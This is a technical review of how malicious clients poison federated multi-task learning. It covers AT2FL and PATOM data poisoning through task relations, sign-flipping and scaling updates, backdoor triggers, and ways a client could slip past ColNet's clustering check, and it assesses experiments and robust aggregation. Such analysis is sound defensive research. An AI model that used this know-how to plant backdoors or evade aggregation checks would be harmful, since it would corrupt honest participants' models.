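# Malicious Clients in Federated Multi-Task Learning: Attacks Through Shared and Task-Specific Parts, and Robust Aggregation

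## Federated multi-task learning and what a malicious client can do

Federated learning trains machine-learning models on data that stays where people or organisations collected it. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a model on its own data and sends out only the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Multi-task learning, an older technique, trains models for several related tasks together so that a task with few examples can benefit from the examples of the others. In federated multi-task learning, clients keep their data, learn models for different tasks, and share some parameters or relations between their models. For example, one client's model might decide whether the people in photographs are smiling while another's marks where their eyes and mouths are. Both tasks require much the same ability to pick out the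 parts of a face.

An attacker can exploit this sharing, because a client that can improve another client's model through the shared part can also make it worse. The data never leave the client, so nobody else can check what it trained on.

### One round of training

The standard algorithm is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for phones under the direction of a central server. One round goes as follows:

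1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each selected client makes one or more passes over its own examples, adjusting the parameters by gradient descent, that is, in small steps that reduce its error.
3. Each client sends its adjusted parameters back.
4. The server averages what it receives and starts the next round from the result.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client k holds nₖ examples out of a total of n, and arrives at parameters wₖ, the new shared parameters are

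w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging two neural networks trained on handwritten digits would produce a working network. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters. But when they had started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average had a lower error than either network. This is why the server starts every round by sending clients the same parameters, so a malicious client always has an exact copy of the part it wants to attack.

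The averaging formula doesn't limit how far one client can shift the result. A client with a tenth of the weight can shift the average by any amount by adding ten times that amount to its own parameters. Robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the geometric median replace the plain average for this reason.

### Why a single model fails when tasks differ

FedAvg gives every client the same model. *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers* (Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where that cannot work. Five people scored each of 40,000 Flickr photographs for beauty on a scale from 1 to 5. A single model returns one score per photograph, so when the raters disagree, it must be wrong for some of them.

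Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, calculated the error from using a single model for all clients in a simple linear case. Each client's correct outputs come from applying a shared transformation to the input, then the client's own weight vector. The best single model can only reproduce the average of those weight vectors, so its remaining error is half the mean squared distance between each client's true solution and the average solution. This error grows as the clients become more different, and more data does not remove it.

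Some clients would do better to train alone than to share a single model with the others. *A New Look and Convergence Rate of Federated Multi-Task Learning* (2021) compares approaches on clients whose data differ strongly. A single model trained on all the clients' data in one place did worst, models that each client trained alone did better, and methods that related the clients' models to each other did best.

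When clients have different tasks, their models no longer have the same shape, so a plain average is undefined for the last layers. In *FedHCA²*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023) worked with clients that had different image tasks, such as tracing edges, separating objects and estimating depth. They had to split the models into parts before they could apply FedAvg. Average performance per task was then 11.76% worse than when the clients trained alone, and 7.56% worse in a second arrangement of the tasks.

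### Two ways of tying clients together

The alternative is to let each client have its own model and to tie the models together more loosely. Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, did this with an explicit record of which clients resemble each other. Their method, MOCHA, looks for the models and the relations that make a sum of three terms as small as possible. For tasks that form clusters, the sum is

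Σₖ (error of model wₖ on client k's own data) + λ₁ Σⱼₖ Ωⱼₖ (wⱼ · wₖ) + λ₂ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖²

The first term is small when every model fits its own client's data, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing large. The middle term ties the clients' models together through the relationship matrix Ω, which has a row and a column for each client. Its entry Ωⱼₖ multiplies the inner product of the parameters of clients j and k, which is large when the two models point the same way. A negative entry therefore pulls the two models towards each other, a positive entry pushes them apart, and an entry near zero has little effect on the pair. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the penalties relative to the error.

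MOCHA solves this problem by alternating between two steps. In one, the clients improve their models on their own data while Ω stays fixed. In the other, the central node updates Ω while the models stay fixed. The best Ω then depends only on the models, so the central node can compute it without seeing any data. This also creates a security weakness, because a malicious client that changes its own model changes the central node's estimate of how the clients are related. Ω also appears in the gradient that an attacker computes to work out how best to poison its data.

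MOCHA works only with convex losses, such as those of linear classifiers, and the survey *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) calls it unsuitable for deep learning for that reason. Another survey, *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023), adds that MOCHA needs every client to take part in every iteration, though Smith and colleagues allow for a small fraction of clients dropping out occasionally.

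For deep networks, the usual solution is to split the model into a shared backbone and a task-specific head. The backbone layers turn an input into features, and the clients combine their copies of these layers. The head consists of the last layers, which turn features into the output of one task, and it usually stays with the client. In FedPer (Arivazhagan et al.), each client trains both parts together but sends only the backbone to the server, which averages the backbones as in FedAvg. Each client also reports how many examples it holds, and the server uses these counts to weight the average. A client that overstates its count gains influence, and the server has no data to check the count against.

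In FedRep, by Collins and colleagues, a client first trains its head, typically for many steps, on the backbone it has just received, and only then updates the backbone. Honest clients therefore fit their heads closely to whatever backbone they receive, which is relevant to whether a backdoor in the backbone can still work when clients have private heads.

In FedHCA², the method of Lu and colleagues, each model has an encoder (the backbone), a decoder for each task, and a small prediction head. The server merges the encoders by conflict-averse aggregation, which looks for an update that does not conflict too strongly with any client's own update. It also merges the decoders, giving more weight to those whose recent changes resemble each other. Only the prediction heads stay with the clients, so a malicious client can influence more of other clients' models than it could in FedPer.

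None of this strictly needs a server. In *Decentralized Federated Averaging* (2021), each client takes a weighted average of its neighbours' parameters and continues training from there. In *Fully Decentralized Joint Learning of Personalized Models and Collaboration Graphs* (2019), clients learn their own models and a graph of useful partners, also with no central node. *ColNet* (Feng, Kohler and colleagues, 2025) is a decentralized system for clients that share backbones but keep their heads private. Every client sends its backbone to its neighbours, then groups the backbones it receives by how similar they are and how they behave with its own head on its own data. The members of each group average their backbones, and the group's leader for that round exchanges the result with the leaders of the other groups.

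| Method | Source | What others receive or merge | What stays private besides the data | Who combines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCHA | Smith and colleagues | Updates that determine the client's whole model | Nothing | Central node, which also estimates Ω |
| FedPer | Arivazhagan and colleagues | Backbone | Head | Server |
| FedRep | Collins and colleagues | Backbone | Head | Server |
| FedHCA² | Lu and colleagues | Encoder and decoders | Prediction heads | Server |
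| ColNet | Feng and colleagues | Backbone | Head | The clients, through group leaders |

### Different labels and different tasks

The word "task" covers two situations. Under label heterogeneity, clients do the same kind of task with different classes or class proportions. For example, one client sorts pictures of animals and another sorts pictures of vehicles. Under task heterogeneity, clients do different kinds of task, such as classifying faces and locating facial landmarks, with different outputs and error measures. Wang (2025), in *Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems*, a master's thesis from the University of Zurich, makes finer distinctions. The thesis's categories range from clients that see the same classes in different proportions, through clients with separate sets of classes or different numbers of them, to cases where one client classifies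 and another predicts a quantity. Here, the last category counts as task heterogeneity and the others count as label heterogeneity.

Most of the field's methods address the milder case. Feng and colleagues list fifteen methods, including their own, and classify twelve of them, such as MOCHA, FedPer and FedRep, under label heterogeneity. Those twelve overlap heavily with personalised federated learning, which aims to give each client a model that suits its own data. Lu and colleagues call conventional federated multi-task learning a branch of personalised federated learning because it treats each client as a task of its own, even when all the clients do the same sort of work.

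The overlap lets researchers borrow evidence from the larger literature on personalised federated learning, but that evidence is only indirect for federations with different kinds of task. Honest updates to the backbone tend to have something in common when every client classifies images, so an unusual update stands out. If some clients classify images while others measure distances, honest updates can point in opposite directions, and a defence that removes outliers may remove an honest client.

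Several clients may also work on the same task. MOCHA assumes that each client has its own task. *Advancements in Federated Learning* (2023) criticises this assumption as too strong and instead assigns each client to one of a smaller number of tasks. Clients that work on the same task form a task group.

Feng and colleagues used six clients in two task groups of three, a layout that serves as the running example from here on. Clients A1, A2 and A3 recognise attributes in photographs of faces, such as a smile or a hat. Clients B1, B2 and B3 locate five landmarks on faces. All six share a backbone, and each keeps its own head. Client A1 is malicious. It makes up a sixth of the federation but a third of its task group, so any step that first combines backbones within the group gives it twice the weight it would have in an average over all six. Feng and colleagues also ran a version with label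 heterogeneity, in which one group sorted six classes of animals and the other sorted four classes of vehicles.

### The malicious client

A malicious client is a participant that deliberately sends harmful updates or trains on harmful data. Evaluating a defence requires specifying what the client controls, what it knows and what its goal is.

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data but not the training procedure, for instance by relabelling smiling faces as unsmiling. This requires no access to the software, so a person who only supplies or labels the pictures could do it. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the parameters or updates that the client sends, for instance by multiplying an update by five or reversing its direction. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because the attacker can send any update that poisoned data would have produced, and many that no data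 would produce. A client that may send anything is called Byzantine, a term from the study of unreliable computer networks.

The third thing a malicious client can try to control is the aggregation step. If a server does the aggregation, the client has to break into the server first. In ColNet, the members of a group take turns as leader, so A1 would lead every third round without breaking into anything. Within a round, Wang places data poisoning before local training, model poisoning just before the client sends its parameters, and tampering with the aggregation when the groups exchange results.

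An attacker may also control more than one client. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a Sybil attack in which a single adversary who runs the server simulates many fake devices. The survey leaves open what fraction of clients can reasonably be assumed to be compromised. This fraction matters because every robust aggregation rule has a breakdown point, the share of malicious clients at which an attacker can make it fail completely.

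Every client knows its own data, its own head and the current backbone, because it needs them to train. What else it knows depends on the design. In FedPer, a client sees only the average that the server returns. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, each client received the backbones of all five others but did not know their tasks. An attacker could use those backbones to learn what an ordinary update looks like and stay close to it. MOCHA keeps Ω at the central node, so an attacker who needs its values has to obtain or estimate them. Some experiments test a defence severely by giving the attacker more knowledge than a real client would have, so their results are a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

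An attacker's aims fall roughly into three kinds. It may want to make everyone's model worse. It may want to damage one task and leave the others alone, and in a multi-task federation the target can be a task it does not perform itself. For example, A1 classifies attributes but might want to ruin landmark detection. Or it may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A common trigger in experiments is a small mosaic patch in the corner of a photograph. The model behaves normally on clean pictures and gives the attacker's chosen answer on pictures with the patch. An attacker can plant a backdoor in more than one way. Wang notes that some researchers treat backdoors as a separate category, while others class them as data or model poisoning, depending on how the attacker plants them.

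An innocent client can look malicious from outside if it is faulty, for example because it runs out of battery, loses its connection or sends garbled numbers. McMahan and colleagues mention clients that never respond or send corrupted updates, but do not address the problem. Smith and colleagues deal with part of it. They score each client's work in a round from 0, for an exact solution of its local problem, to 1, for no progress, and show that MOCHA still converges when some clients occasionally score 1. We can conclude little about malicious clients from this result, because an update that makes the local problem worse would score above 1, outside the range they allow, and a client that solves its problem exactly on poisoned data would score 0, the best possible score.

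An honest client with an unusual task can also be mistaken for a malicious one. If B2 and B3 left the six-client federation, B1 would be the only client locating landmarks, alongside three classifiers, and its updates might well be the furthest from the average. A server that sees only parameters could not tell from them whether B1 was malicious.

### Spillover

Spillover is the harm an attack does to honest clients. When A1 attacks, the honest clients are the other five, and spillover is counted separately for those in A1's task group (A2 and A3) and those in other groups (B1, B2 and B3). Measuring it requires training the federation twice, with and without the attack, and comparing the honest clients' results.

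The count should exclude harm to A1's own model. A1 could have ruined that model without joining a federation, and it can keep a clean copy for its own use. Including it can also be very misleading. In the animal group of Feng and colleagues, one client attacked by training on random wrong labels, and its own F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.77 to 0.05. The other two clients in the group stayed at about 0.73. An average over all three would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.51, which would have looked like a serious attack even though no honest client had lost anything.

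The two groups also need separate figures because an F1 score for attributes and a squared error for landmarks have no common scale. Neither measure is enough for backdoors, because a successful backdoor leaves performance on ordinary inputs intact. For these attacks, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the output the attacker chose. This rate should also be measured on the honest clients' models.

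Whether a spillover is serious depends on how much the honest clients gain by taking part. Without any attack, ColNet raised the average F1 score of the animal classifiers from 0.669, when each trained alone, to 0.769. It raised the score of the face-attribute classifiers only from 0.570 to 0.605. A loss of 0.04 would leave the animal classifiers with more than half of their gain, but the face-attribute classifiers would score lower than if they had trained alone.

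## Task relatedness as a path for poisoned data

In multi-task learning, an attacker that cannot reach one task's data can still damage that task by poisoning a related task's data, because training carries information from one task's data into the other task's model. Researchers first developed this attack for ordinary multi-task learning, where one computer holds every task's data, and later adapted it to federated learning.

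### The attack on centralised multi-task learning

Zhao, An and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, give the example of a recommendation service that treats each user as a task. An attacker usually cannot change other users' feedback, but can open fake accounts and send carefully chosen feedback from them. If the service comes to treat the fake users as similar to some real ones, the fake feedback affects the recommendations those real users see.

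The models in their work are linear. Training looks for the models and the task relations that minimise

Σᵢ (average error of model wᵢ on task i's data) + (λ₁/2) ‖W‖² + (λ₂/2) tr(W Ω⁻¹ Wᵀ)

W is a matrix with one model in each column, and tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Ω is a covariance matrix here. A positive entry means that two tasks are related, a negative one that they pull in opposite directions, and a zero that they are unrelated. (In the MOCHA formula a negative entry pulls two models together. The signs differ because this penalty contains the inverse of Ω.)

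Zhao and colleagues show that each model that solves this problem is a weighted sum of the training examples of all the tasks, not just its own:

wₚ = Σᵢ Φᵢₚ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, with Φ = Ω(λ₁Ω + λ₂I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, αᵢⱼ measures how strongly example j of task i influences the solution, and Φᵢₚ sets how much of that influence reaches the model of task p. Suppose there are two tasks, both diagonal entries of Ω are 0.5, and λ₁ = λ₂. If the off-diagonal entry is 0, one task's examples have no weight in the other task's model. If it is 0.4, an example has about two thirds as much weight in the other task's model as in its own.

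Their algorithm, PATOM, uses this formula to estimate how the target's error would change if a poisoned example moved slightly. It then moves the example in the direction that increases this error, retrains all the models and repeats. Zhao and colleagues tested PATOM on predicting a robot arm's seven joint torques, detecting landmines in 29 fields and recognizing handwritten digits. In convergence tests on the robot arm and landmine data, it converged within ten rounds. They report that poisoning related tasks could significantly degrade performance on the target tasks, as poisoning the targets directly did.

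They also tracked Ω during the attacks and found that the tasks receiving poisoned data became strongly correlated with one another, which they suggest as a clue for defenders. This correlation is weak evidence of an attack, because related honest tasks are also strongly correlated, and Ω is designed to find them.

### AT2FL

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, carried the idea over to the federated setting with an attack on the MOCHA formulation. They call it AT2FL, short for "attack on federated learning". The attacker has a set of target clients that it wants to harm and a set of source clients whose training data it can add to. Like Zhao and colleagues, they distinguish three cases:

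- In a **direct attack**, the sources are the targets. For example, someone feeds counterfeit sensor readings to the very phones whose activity recognition they want to ruin.
- In an **indirect attack**, no source is a target. The poisoned data go to other phones, and the harm has to travel through the relations between the models.
- In a **hybrid attack**, the attacker poisons some of the targets and some other clients at the same time.

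If client A1 in the six-client federation trained on poisoned data to harm B1, the attack would be indirect. Only indirect attacks cause spillover as defined earlier, because in a direct attack the damaged clients are the ones that trained on the poisoned data.

The system under attack trains by minimising the three-term MOCHA sum. The attacker's problem has two levels, one inside the other:

- Upper level: choose the poisoned data on the source clients to maximise Σₜ loss(Dₜ, wₜ), summed over the targets t.
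- Lower level: the models W and the matrix Ω are whatever ordinary training produces from the clean and poisoned data together.

Dₜ is the clean training data of target t, and wₜ is its model. The attacker therefore picks its data in view of how everyone will respond to them, including the honest clients, who follow the normal procedure throughout. No formula gives the trained models directly as a function of the poisoned data, so AT2FL works in rounds:

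1. The attacker puts randomly initialised examples on the source clients. Their labels stay fixed from then on.
2. All clients take a training step on the data they hold, and W and Ω change accordingly.
3. The attacker shifts the features of each poisoned example in the direction that raises the targets' loss. Then step 2 follows again.

The shift in step 3 is a projected gradient step. If x̂ₛ is a poisoned example on source client s, H the total loss of the targets and η the step size, then

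x̂ₛ ← Proj(x̂ₛ + η ∇H)

The projection shrinks x̂ₛ to length r if it is longer than r and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Without this limit, the attacker could do damage just by using very large values.

For squared error, the part of the gradient that comes from one example of target t, with features xₜ and correct output yₜ, is

2(wₜ · xₜ − yₜ) · xₜ · Δα̂ₛ · Ω(t,s)

The first part, up to and including xₜ, is how much the target's loss changes when its model changes. The rest is how much the target's model changes when the poisoned example moves. Δα̂ₛ is the latest adjustment to the poisoned example's influence on the solution, and Ω(t,s) is the entry of the relationship matrix that links the two clients. The gradient for classifiers trained with the hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines) ends in the same factor.

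Some small numbers show what Ω(t,s) does. Suppose there is one feature. The target's model predicts 1.5 for an example with xₜ = 2 and a correct value of 1, and Δα̂ₛ is 0.1. The factors before Ω(t,s) then multiply to 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. With a step size of 1, one step has roughly these effects:

| Ω(t,s) | Shift of the poisoned example | Rise in the target's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
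| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0256 |

When Ω(t,s) is zero, the attacker has no direction in which to shift its example, and shifting it would not affect the target's model anyway. The third entry is 16 times the second, but one step does 256 times as much harm, because Ω(t,s) scales both how far the attacker shifts its example and how far the target's model moves in response.

### When a zero does not close the path

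The factor Ω(t,s) is a simplification that can mislead a defender. The derivation by Smith and colleagues shows that the models in the MOCHA objective depend on the inverse of λ₁Ω + λ₂I, which can have a nonzero entry where the matrix itself has a zero.

Consider an example with three clients, a source, a go-between and a target, where λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. Ω has the entry −0.5 between the go-between and each of the other two clients, which pulls those pairs of models together, and zeros everywhere else. The source and target therefore have no direct link, but the inverse of λ₁Ω + λ₂I has the entry 1 between source and go-between and 0.5 between source and target. A poisoned example on the source thus moves the target's model half as far as it moves the go-between's, even though the AT2FL gradient for the source and target is zero. Smith and colleagues note that in one version of their method,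 a zero in Ω means that two models are independent *given all the others*. Poisoned data on one client is certain not to affect another client's model only if no chain of nonzero entries in Ω connects the two.

Sun and colleagues plot Ω as a matrix of correlations, which is closer to PATOM's reading of it than to the objective they state. A correlation between two tasks can already reflect what both share with a third, so looking up single entries of Ω loses less information under that reading. Under either reading, a central node should compute the inverse (or PATOM's Φ) instead to find which clients can harm which.

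*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) provides separate evidence that poison can pass through intermediaries. Its clients learned from their neighbours without a central server, and the attacker flipped training labels at some of them. The damage spread over several hops. The system was not multi-task and had no Ω. The attacker also picked the clients that had performed best on their own, which a real attacker might not be able to identify.

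### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested AT2FL on four collections of data:

- Endoscopy images, divided among six simulated clinics. Each clinic separates healthy images from images with lesions, and the clinics see different diseases.
- Motion readings from the phones of 30 people. Each client tells sitting from other activities.
- Radar measurements from 29 regions. Each client tells landmines from clutter.
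- Medical measurements from 42 patients with Parkinson's disease. Each client predicts one patient's symptom score, in one version the total score and in another the motor score.

Within each collection, all clients do the same kind of task on different data. The results therefore apply to federated multi-task learning in MOCHA's sense, but they provide no direct evidence about federations with task heterogeneity.

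In every run, a random half of the clients were targets. The indirect attack used an equal number of the remaining clients as sources, so it used nearly all of them. The hybrid attack drew the same number of sources at random from all clients. Each source received poisoned examples equal to 20% of its clean data. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also injected randomly chosen examples that AT2FL had not optimised. The figures below are means over ten runs. The first four rows give the percentage of wrong classifications, and the Parkinson rows give the root mean squared error in points of the symptom score.

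| Data | No attack | Random indirect | Indirect | Hybrid | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| Human activity | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Landmine | 5.7 | 5.7 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| *Mean of the three* | 5.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 14.5 | 23.9 |
| Parkinson, total score | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 44.9 |
| Parkinson, motor score | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 17.0 | 33.0 |

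The direct attack did by far the most damage, raising the mean classification error from 5.0% to 23.9%. The targets trained on the poisoned data themselves, so this increase is not evidence that the links between tasks made them vulnerable. They might have done just as badly outside any federation, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

The hybrid results are hard to use for the same reason. The sources were drawn from all clients, so about half of the sources were also targets. The hybrid error of 14.5% is close to 15.0%, the midpoint between the direct and indirect results, so there is no sign that the two kinds of poisoning reinforce each other.

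The indirect attack raised the mean error by one percentage point, to 6.1%. Random examples on the same clients raised it by only about a tenth of a point, so most of the effect came from the optimisation. On the endoscopy and activity data, the rise was no larger than the uncertainty Sun and colleagues give for their means. On the landmine data, the error rose by well more than the uncertainty, from 5.7% (±0.3) to 7.4% (±0.4).

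Their abstract nevertheless describes the system as "very sensitive" to both direct and indirect poisoning. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2021) say only "sensitive" in the journal version. "Very sensitive" fits the direct attacks but is too strong for the indirect ones.

Sun and colleagues attribute the landmine result to the relations between the clients. In their plots of Ω, targets and sources are highly correlated for the landmine data, while the Parkinson clients are not closely related and the values for endoscopy are low. Expressing the indirect damage as a share of the direct damage on the same data allows comparison across different error measures. As the formula predicts, this share is highest for landmines, at 22%, compared with 2% for endoscopy, 3% for human activity, and 4% and 9% for the two Parkinson scores.

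The raw errors fit the task-relatedness explanation less well. Under the indirect attack, the error for the Parkinson motor score rose by 66%, about twice the relative rise for landmines, even though the patients' models were only loosely tied. This may be partly because squared error gives great weight to unusual points. Even random examples, injected directly, nearly tripled the motor-score error. More fundamentally, no experiment varied Ω while holding the data fixed, so the explanation rests on comparing one collection of strongly related tasks with three others that differ from it in many ways.

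Increasing the amount of poisoned data from 5% to 40% of the clean data generally did more damage. The indirect attack had almost no effect on the endoscopy clinics at any of these levels. Sun and colleagues attributed this to the low values in Ω and to each clinic's ability to learn a good classifier without help.

A one-point rise in error may still matter to clients that gain little from taking part. On the activity data, Smith and colleagues measured an error of 1.34% for clients training alone and 0.46% with multi-task learning, a gain of 0.88 points. The indirect attack raised the error by 0.85 points on the same data, which would cancel nearly all of that gain. The comparison is rough, because Sun and colleagues' system had an error of 2.59% even without an attack, worse than training alone in the earlier work. Smith and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalties by cross-validation,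 whereas Sun and colleagues used a single setting for all their data. Sun and colleagues' clients may have gained little from each other, which would also have left little for an indirect attack to exploit.

### What the attacker needed

To compute the gradient in AT2FL, the attacker needs the target's training examples xₜ with their correct outputs yₜ, the target's model wₜ, and Ω. In federated learning the examples never leave the target, and in MOCHA the central node keeps Ω. For PATOM, Zhao and colleagues openly assume that the attacker has full knowledge. They follow a principle from cryptography, that a system should be judged as if the enemy knew how it works, and add that attackers can learn about a model from insiders or by sending it queries. This is a reasonable defence of assuming that the attacker knows the model, but it is less convincing for the target's private data. An attacker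 could use similar data of its own instead, but neither team measured how much damage the attack would still do.

The attacker also has to produce the poisoned examples. For the endoscopy data, Sun and colleagues first used an existing neural network to convert every image into 128 numbers, and AT2FL then adjusted such numbers directly. An attacker who can only supply images would have to find one that yields the desired numbers, and Sun and colleagues did not check whether such an image exists.

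The number of malicious clients is also very high. In the indirect attack, roughly half the clients were malicious, and they raised the other half's error by a point. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the real impact of poisoning on federated systems in production is not fully understood. They call for experiments with realistic attackers and with simple defences switched on, and the AT2FL experiments had neither.

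These assumptions all favour the attacker, but the method also has limits that a more capable attacker could overcome. Both PATOM and AT2FL treat Ω as a constant when computing the gradient, although it changes during training. Neither attack is designed to make a source look more closely related to its target. A malicious client that first sent a model resembling the target's might raise the entry of Ω that links them before starting to do harm. The measured effect of one point is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an indirect attack could achieve.

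These experiments used no defence, and the usual robust aggregation rules would need changes to work with MOCHA. Those rules replace an average of many updates to one shared model, but in MOCHA each client updates its own model, and that update affects the other models through the relations between tasks. Smith and colleagues describe a variant in which several clients share a task and the central node sums their results. A robust rule could replace that sum if the task has enough honest clients.

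The other option is to weaken the relations between clients. The central node could shrink the entries that tie a suspect client to the rest, or, in other designs, each client could weight its neighbours by their models' loss on its own data. But the links that spread the effects of poisoned data also let clients benefit from sharing, so if the suspect is honest, both it and the honest clients linked to it lose some of that benefit.

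### Later work

Few researchers have followed this up. In 2025, Wang reviewed about 25 papers on the security of multi-task learning and found that work on poisoning was still limited. The thesis also adapts a simplified version of AT2FL to deep networks that share a backbone. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) summarises AT2FL as changing local training samples to raise the loss on local clean data, which fits the direct attack better than the indirect one.

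The closest thing to an extension is FAAMT, the Federated Adversarial Attack for Multi-Task Learning (2023). Its derivation follows AT2FL almost step by step, with the same three kinds of attack, two-level problem and projected step. It adds a stage that also optimises the labels of the poisoned data. From its name and mathematics, FAAMT appears to be a second test of the path through Ω, this time against defences such as Krum and the trimmed mean.

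The experiments tested ordinary label flipping in ordinary federated learning. Ten clients trained a single global model, and up to five of them relabeled one class as another. There were no separate tasks, no target clients distinct from the sources and no relationship matrix, so the experiments did not test whether damage spreads through task relatedness. The main finding was that the F1 score of the flipped class fell sharply with 20% malicious clients, and that performance on the class receiving the false labels also declined.

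FAAMT is unclear even as a test of label flipping. It names CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as its data, yet reports results for a "Digit 5" class. It also reports an accuracy near 98% for a simple logistic regression, which is plausible for handwritten digits but far above what such a model reaches on CIFAR-10. FAAMT therefore neither confirms nor weakens the AT2FL result, and its figures for Krum and the other defences do not apply to indirect attacks.

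## How far damage spreads through a shared backbone

In the MOCHA experiments, about half of the clients had to be malicious to raise the other half's error by one percentage point. In FedPer, FedRep and ColNet, damage spreads through the shared backbone instead of a relationship matrix, so how far it spreads depends on how the system combines the clients' copies of the backbone. Researchers at the University of Zurich attacked ColNet, the decentralized system in the running example, using one malicious client out of six, and reported the results for each client.

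### One round of ColNet

The clients train ResNet-18, a standard image network. Its last residual block and output layer form the private head, and the earlier layers form the backbone. If "last residual block" means the last of the network's four stages, as seems likely, about three quarters of the parameters never leave the client.

In the version that Feng and colleagues released in October 2025, one round has five stages:

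1. **Local training.** Each client trains its backbone and head for two passes over its own data.
2. **Exchange.** Each client sends its backbone to the other five.
3. **Clustering and averaging.** Each client sorts the six backbones into two groups and replaces its own backbone with the plain average of its group.
4. **Aggregation between groups.** Each group's leader computes how far the group's average has moved since the last round. The leaders exchange these group updates, and each merges them by a conflict-averse rule and adds the result to its own group's average.
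5. **Redistribution.** Each leader sends the new backbone to the members of its group.

Clustering is the only step in which a client examines what it has received. Client A2, for example, attaches its own head to each backbone and runs the resulting models on its own data. It then computes three numbers for every pair of backbones: the cosine similarity of their parameters, a score based on their losses, and a score based on how strongly their outputs react to small changes in the features. The affinity of a pair is a weighted sum of the three,

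S = αC + βΛ + γJ, with α + β + γ = 1

where Λ and J fall as the losses and the sensitivities rise. A standard method, spectral clustering, then divides the clients so that affinities are high within groups and low between them.

The formulas suggest that this step is a weak defence. The loss score of a pair depends on the mean of the two backbones' losses on A2's data. Suppose these losses are 0.2 for A2's own backbone, 0.3 for A3's, and 0.9 each for B1's and B2's. The mean is then 0.25 for A2 and A3, 0.55 for A2 and B1, and 0.9 for B1 and B2. By this score, B1 is closer to A2 than to B2, although B1 and B2 have the same task. The score therefore measures whether both backbones work for A2. A visibly damaged backbone would get low affinities with all the others, but one that still works with A2's head would not.

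The cosine score compares whole backbones, which hides what changed in the latest round. Suppose a backbone has length 10 and an update of length 1 is at right angles to it. Adding the update and subtracting it produce two backbones with a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the updates are opposites. A client that reverses its update may therefore get almost the same score as if it had not.

Detecting the attacker could even increase its influence. Feng and colleagues set the number of groups to two. If A1's backbone differed from all the others, A1 might end up alone in one group, with the five honest clients in the other. A1 would then be its own leader, and its update would make up half of the exchange between groups, compared with a sixth in a correctly formed group of three.

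The attack experiments probably did not test any of this. In ColNet's first version, from January 2025, Feng and colleagues assigned clients to groups by task before training began, and Wang describes the same fixed groups in the thesis that reports the attacks. The October version adds clustering, but many of its attack results match the thesis to three decimal places, so they almost certainly come from the same runs.

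### One bad update in a group of three

Suppose the backbone has a single parameter and every honest client's update raises it by 1. If A1 is honest too, the group's average update is 1. A1 can interfere in two simple ways:

- In **sign flipping**, A1 reverses its update. The average becomes (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3.
- In **scaling**, A1 multiplies its update, here by five. The average becomes (5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 7/3.

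Sign flipping cuts the group's progress to a third but does not change its direction. To reverse the average, A1 would have to send less than −2, which means flipping its update and more than doubling it. Scaling moves the group in the direction of A1's honest update, but much too far. In a network with millions of parameters, the clients' honest updates also differ, so scaling moves the group towards what suits A1's data in particular.

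Sign flipping may therefore delay learning more than it causes lasting damage. Wang stopped every run after 15 rounds, so the thesis doesn't show whether the honest clients would have caught up with more training.

If the average covered all six clients, the reversed update would leave two thirds of the honest progress instead of one third. The group is also too small for some defenses, such as Krum, which needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker.

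### The conflict-averse rule

Groups with different tasks may need to change the backbone in opposite directions, and a plain average would then favour whichever update is larger. Lu and colleagues designed the conflict-averse rule in FedHCA² to reduce this problem, basing it on CAGrad, an algorithm for training one network on several tasks at once. ColNet uses a simplified form of the rule. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes CAGrad as improving the task whose loss is falling most slowly, while still converging to the optimum of the average loss. That guarantee applies to gradients computed from the tasks' real losses, but a malicious client can send other updates instead.

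Let Δᵢ be the update of group i and Δ̄ the mean of the group updates. The rule looks for the merged update U that solves

maximise minᵢ ⟨Δᵢ, U⟩, subject to ‖U − Δ̄‖ ≤ c‖Δ̄‖

The inner product ⟨Δᵢ, U⟩ is positive when U points roughly the same way as group i's own update. The rule makes the smallest of these products as large as it can, which helps the group that the merged update serves worst. The constant c, at least 0 and less than 1, limits how far U may move away from the mean. The solution has the form

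U = Δ̄ + c‖Δ̄‖ · V/‖V‖

where V is a weighted sum of the group updates, with the weights chosen to reduce the conflict. Wang set c to 0.4.

If two groups have updates of +1 and −0.6, their mean is 0.2, and the bound keeps U within 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of that mean, between 0.12 and 0.28. Every value in this range opposes the second group's update, so the rule minimises the conflict by choosing the smallest, U = 0.12.

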